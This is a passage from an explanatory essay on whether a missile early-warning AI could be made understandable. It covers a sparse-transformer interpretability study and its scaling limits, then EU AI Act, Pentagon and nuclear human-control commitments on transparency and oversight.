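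Some whole predictions could also be interpreted. Given a story in which hungry Jack "went looking for something to", the model assigned "eat" a probability of 0.98. Leaving only 11 of its neurons on preserved 95 percent of that probability, while turning off only those 11 reduced it to about a fifth. For 14 of 15 further prompts, the researchers found a circuit of at most 50 neurons that did as well, and the median circuit had 12 neurons.

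The model is also useful for testing other tools, because researchers know which neurons its layers use. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on one layer and compared the directions these tools found with the real ones. The average cosine similarity was 0.47 for the autoencoder and 0.71 for the transcoder, so neither recovered the neurons exactly. The researchers also trained an ordinary layer with an eighth as many neurons to imitate the sparse one, and each of its neurons typically mixed about 150 of the original neurons. This is some evidence that fitting a computation into fewer neurons can mix them together, although the small layer learned by copying another layer and not from text.

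The Sparse Transformer needed eight times as many neurons as the ordinary model in the first row of the table to reach the same loss. The missile model would grow from 8 billion weights to about 46 billion if the same ratio held. A government could afford that, but nobody has shown that the ratio holds at that size. The Sparse Transformer has only about 22 million weights, not counting its word tables, and Korznikov and colleagues say it is too small to represent abstract reasoning or much knowledge of the world.

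Even if its neurons were readable, a large model's computation would still be long. With eight active neurons per layer for each patch, a 40-layer missile model would have about 330,000 active neurons per image. The sparsity applies only to the MLP blocks, so attention would remain unexplained. For now, a warning centre that insisted on a fully readable model would have to use something much simpler than a deep transformer, such as rules about heat and trajectory.

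### What laws and governments require

Laws on AI often require transparency, but a duty to inform people about a system is different from a duty to understand how it works. The leaflet in a box of lithium tablets lists doses and side effects, even though the drug's mechanism is uncertain.

The European Union's AI Act mostly imposes duties of the first kind. Three of its articles bear on opacity in high-risk systems, a category that includes many used in hiring, credit and policing:

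- Article 13 requires providers to make a system transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output and use it properly. They must supply instructions that cover matters such as accuracy and known risks.
- Article 14 requires human oversight. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, stay alert to automation bias, and override the output.
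- Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring people to understand a model, but someone could learn a model's limitations through thorough testing without knowing how it computes its outputs. Under Article 86, a bank might have to tell an applicant that a credit score counted heavily against her, but it wouldn't have to trace the score through the layers of a network.

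The EU has also postponed the high-risk duties, including those in Articles 13 and 14. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system. The missile model would be exempt in any case, because the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

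The U.S. Department of Defense adopted principles in 2020 that require its AI to be "traceable". Relevant staff should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how it was developed and how it operates, and its methods, data sources and documentation should be auditable. A 2023 directive on autonomous weapons repeats the requirement. The missile model's developers could meet much of it by keeping good records of the training data and code. But Creel's distinction between the two algorithms implies that these records would describe only how the model learned its rules, not what the rules are.

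In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) propose requiring developers to state what they claim about a system, support each claim with evidence and keep checking it after deployment. The group includes staff of the Pentagon's AI office, but the framework is not official policy. It treats explainability as one way to control some risks, so an opaque model could pass if the other evidence gave enough confidence.

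*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) found no binding standards for how countries design, validate or deploy military AI. It calls for stricter oversight of systems that depend on machine learning and help with decisions about lethal force. It is unclear whether a missile-warning model would qualify, because the proposal centres on targeting and the model only reports a possible launch.

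Governments have made political commitments about human control of nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly said they would keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use these weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The first statement is broader because it includes the word "informing". An early-warning alert informs a decision about nuclear use, so the three Western governments have committed to human involvement at that stage too. The American and Chinese statement covers only the decision itself, so a country could honour it even if software produced every warning that reached its leader.

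Neither statement requires anyone to understand the software. The duty officer's approval of the 0.94 score would count as human involvement even if she had no idea what had caused that score. A duty to understand the software would have to go further, perhaps by requiring the developers to name the main cues behind the model's alerts, show by editing images that those cues change the score, and tell the officer which cues they could not identify.
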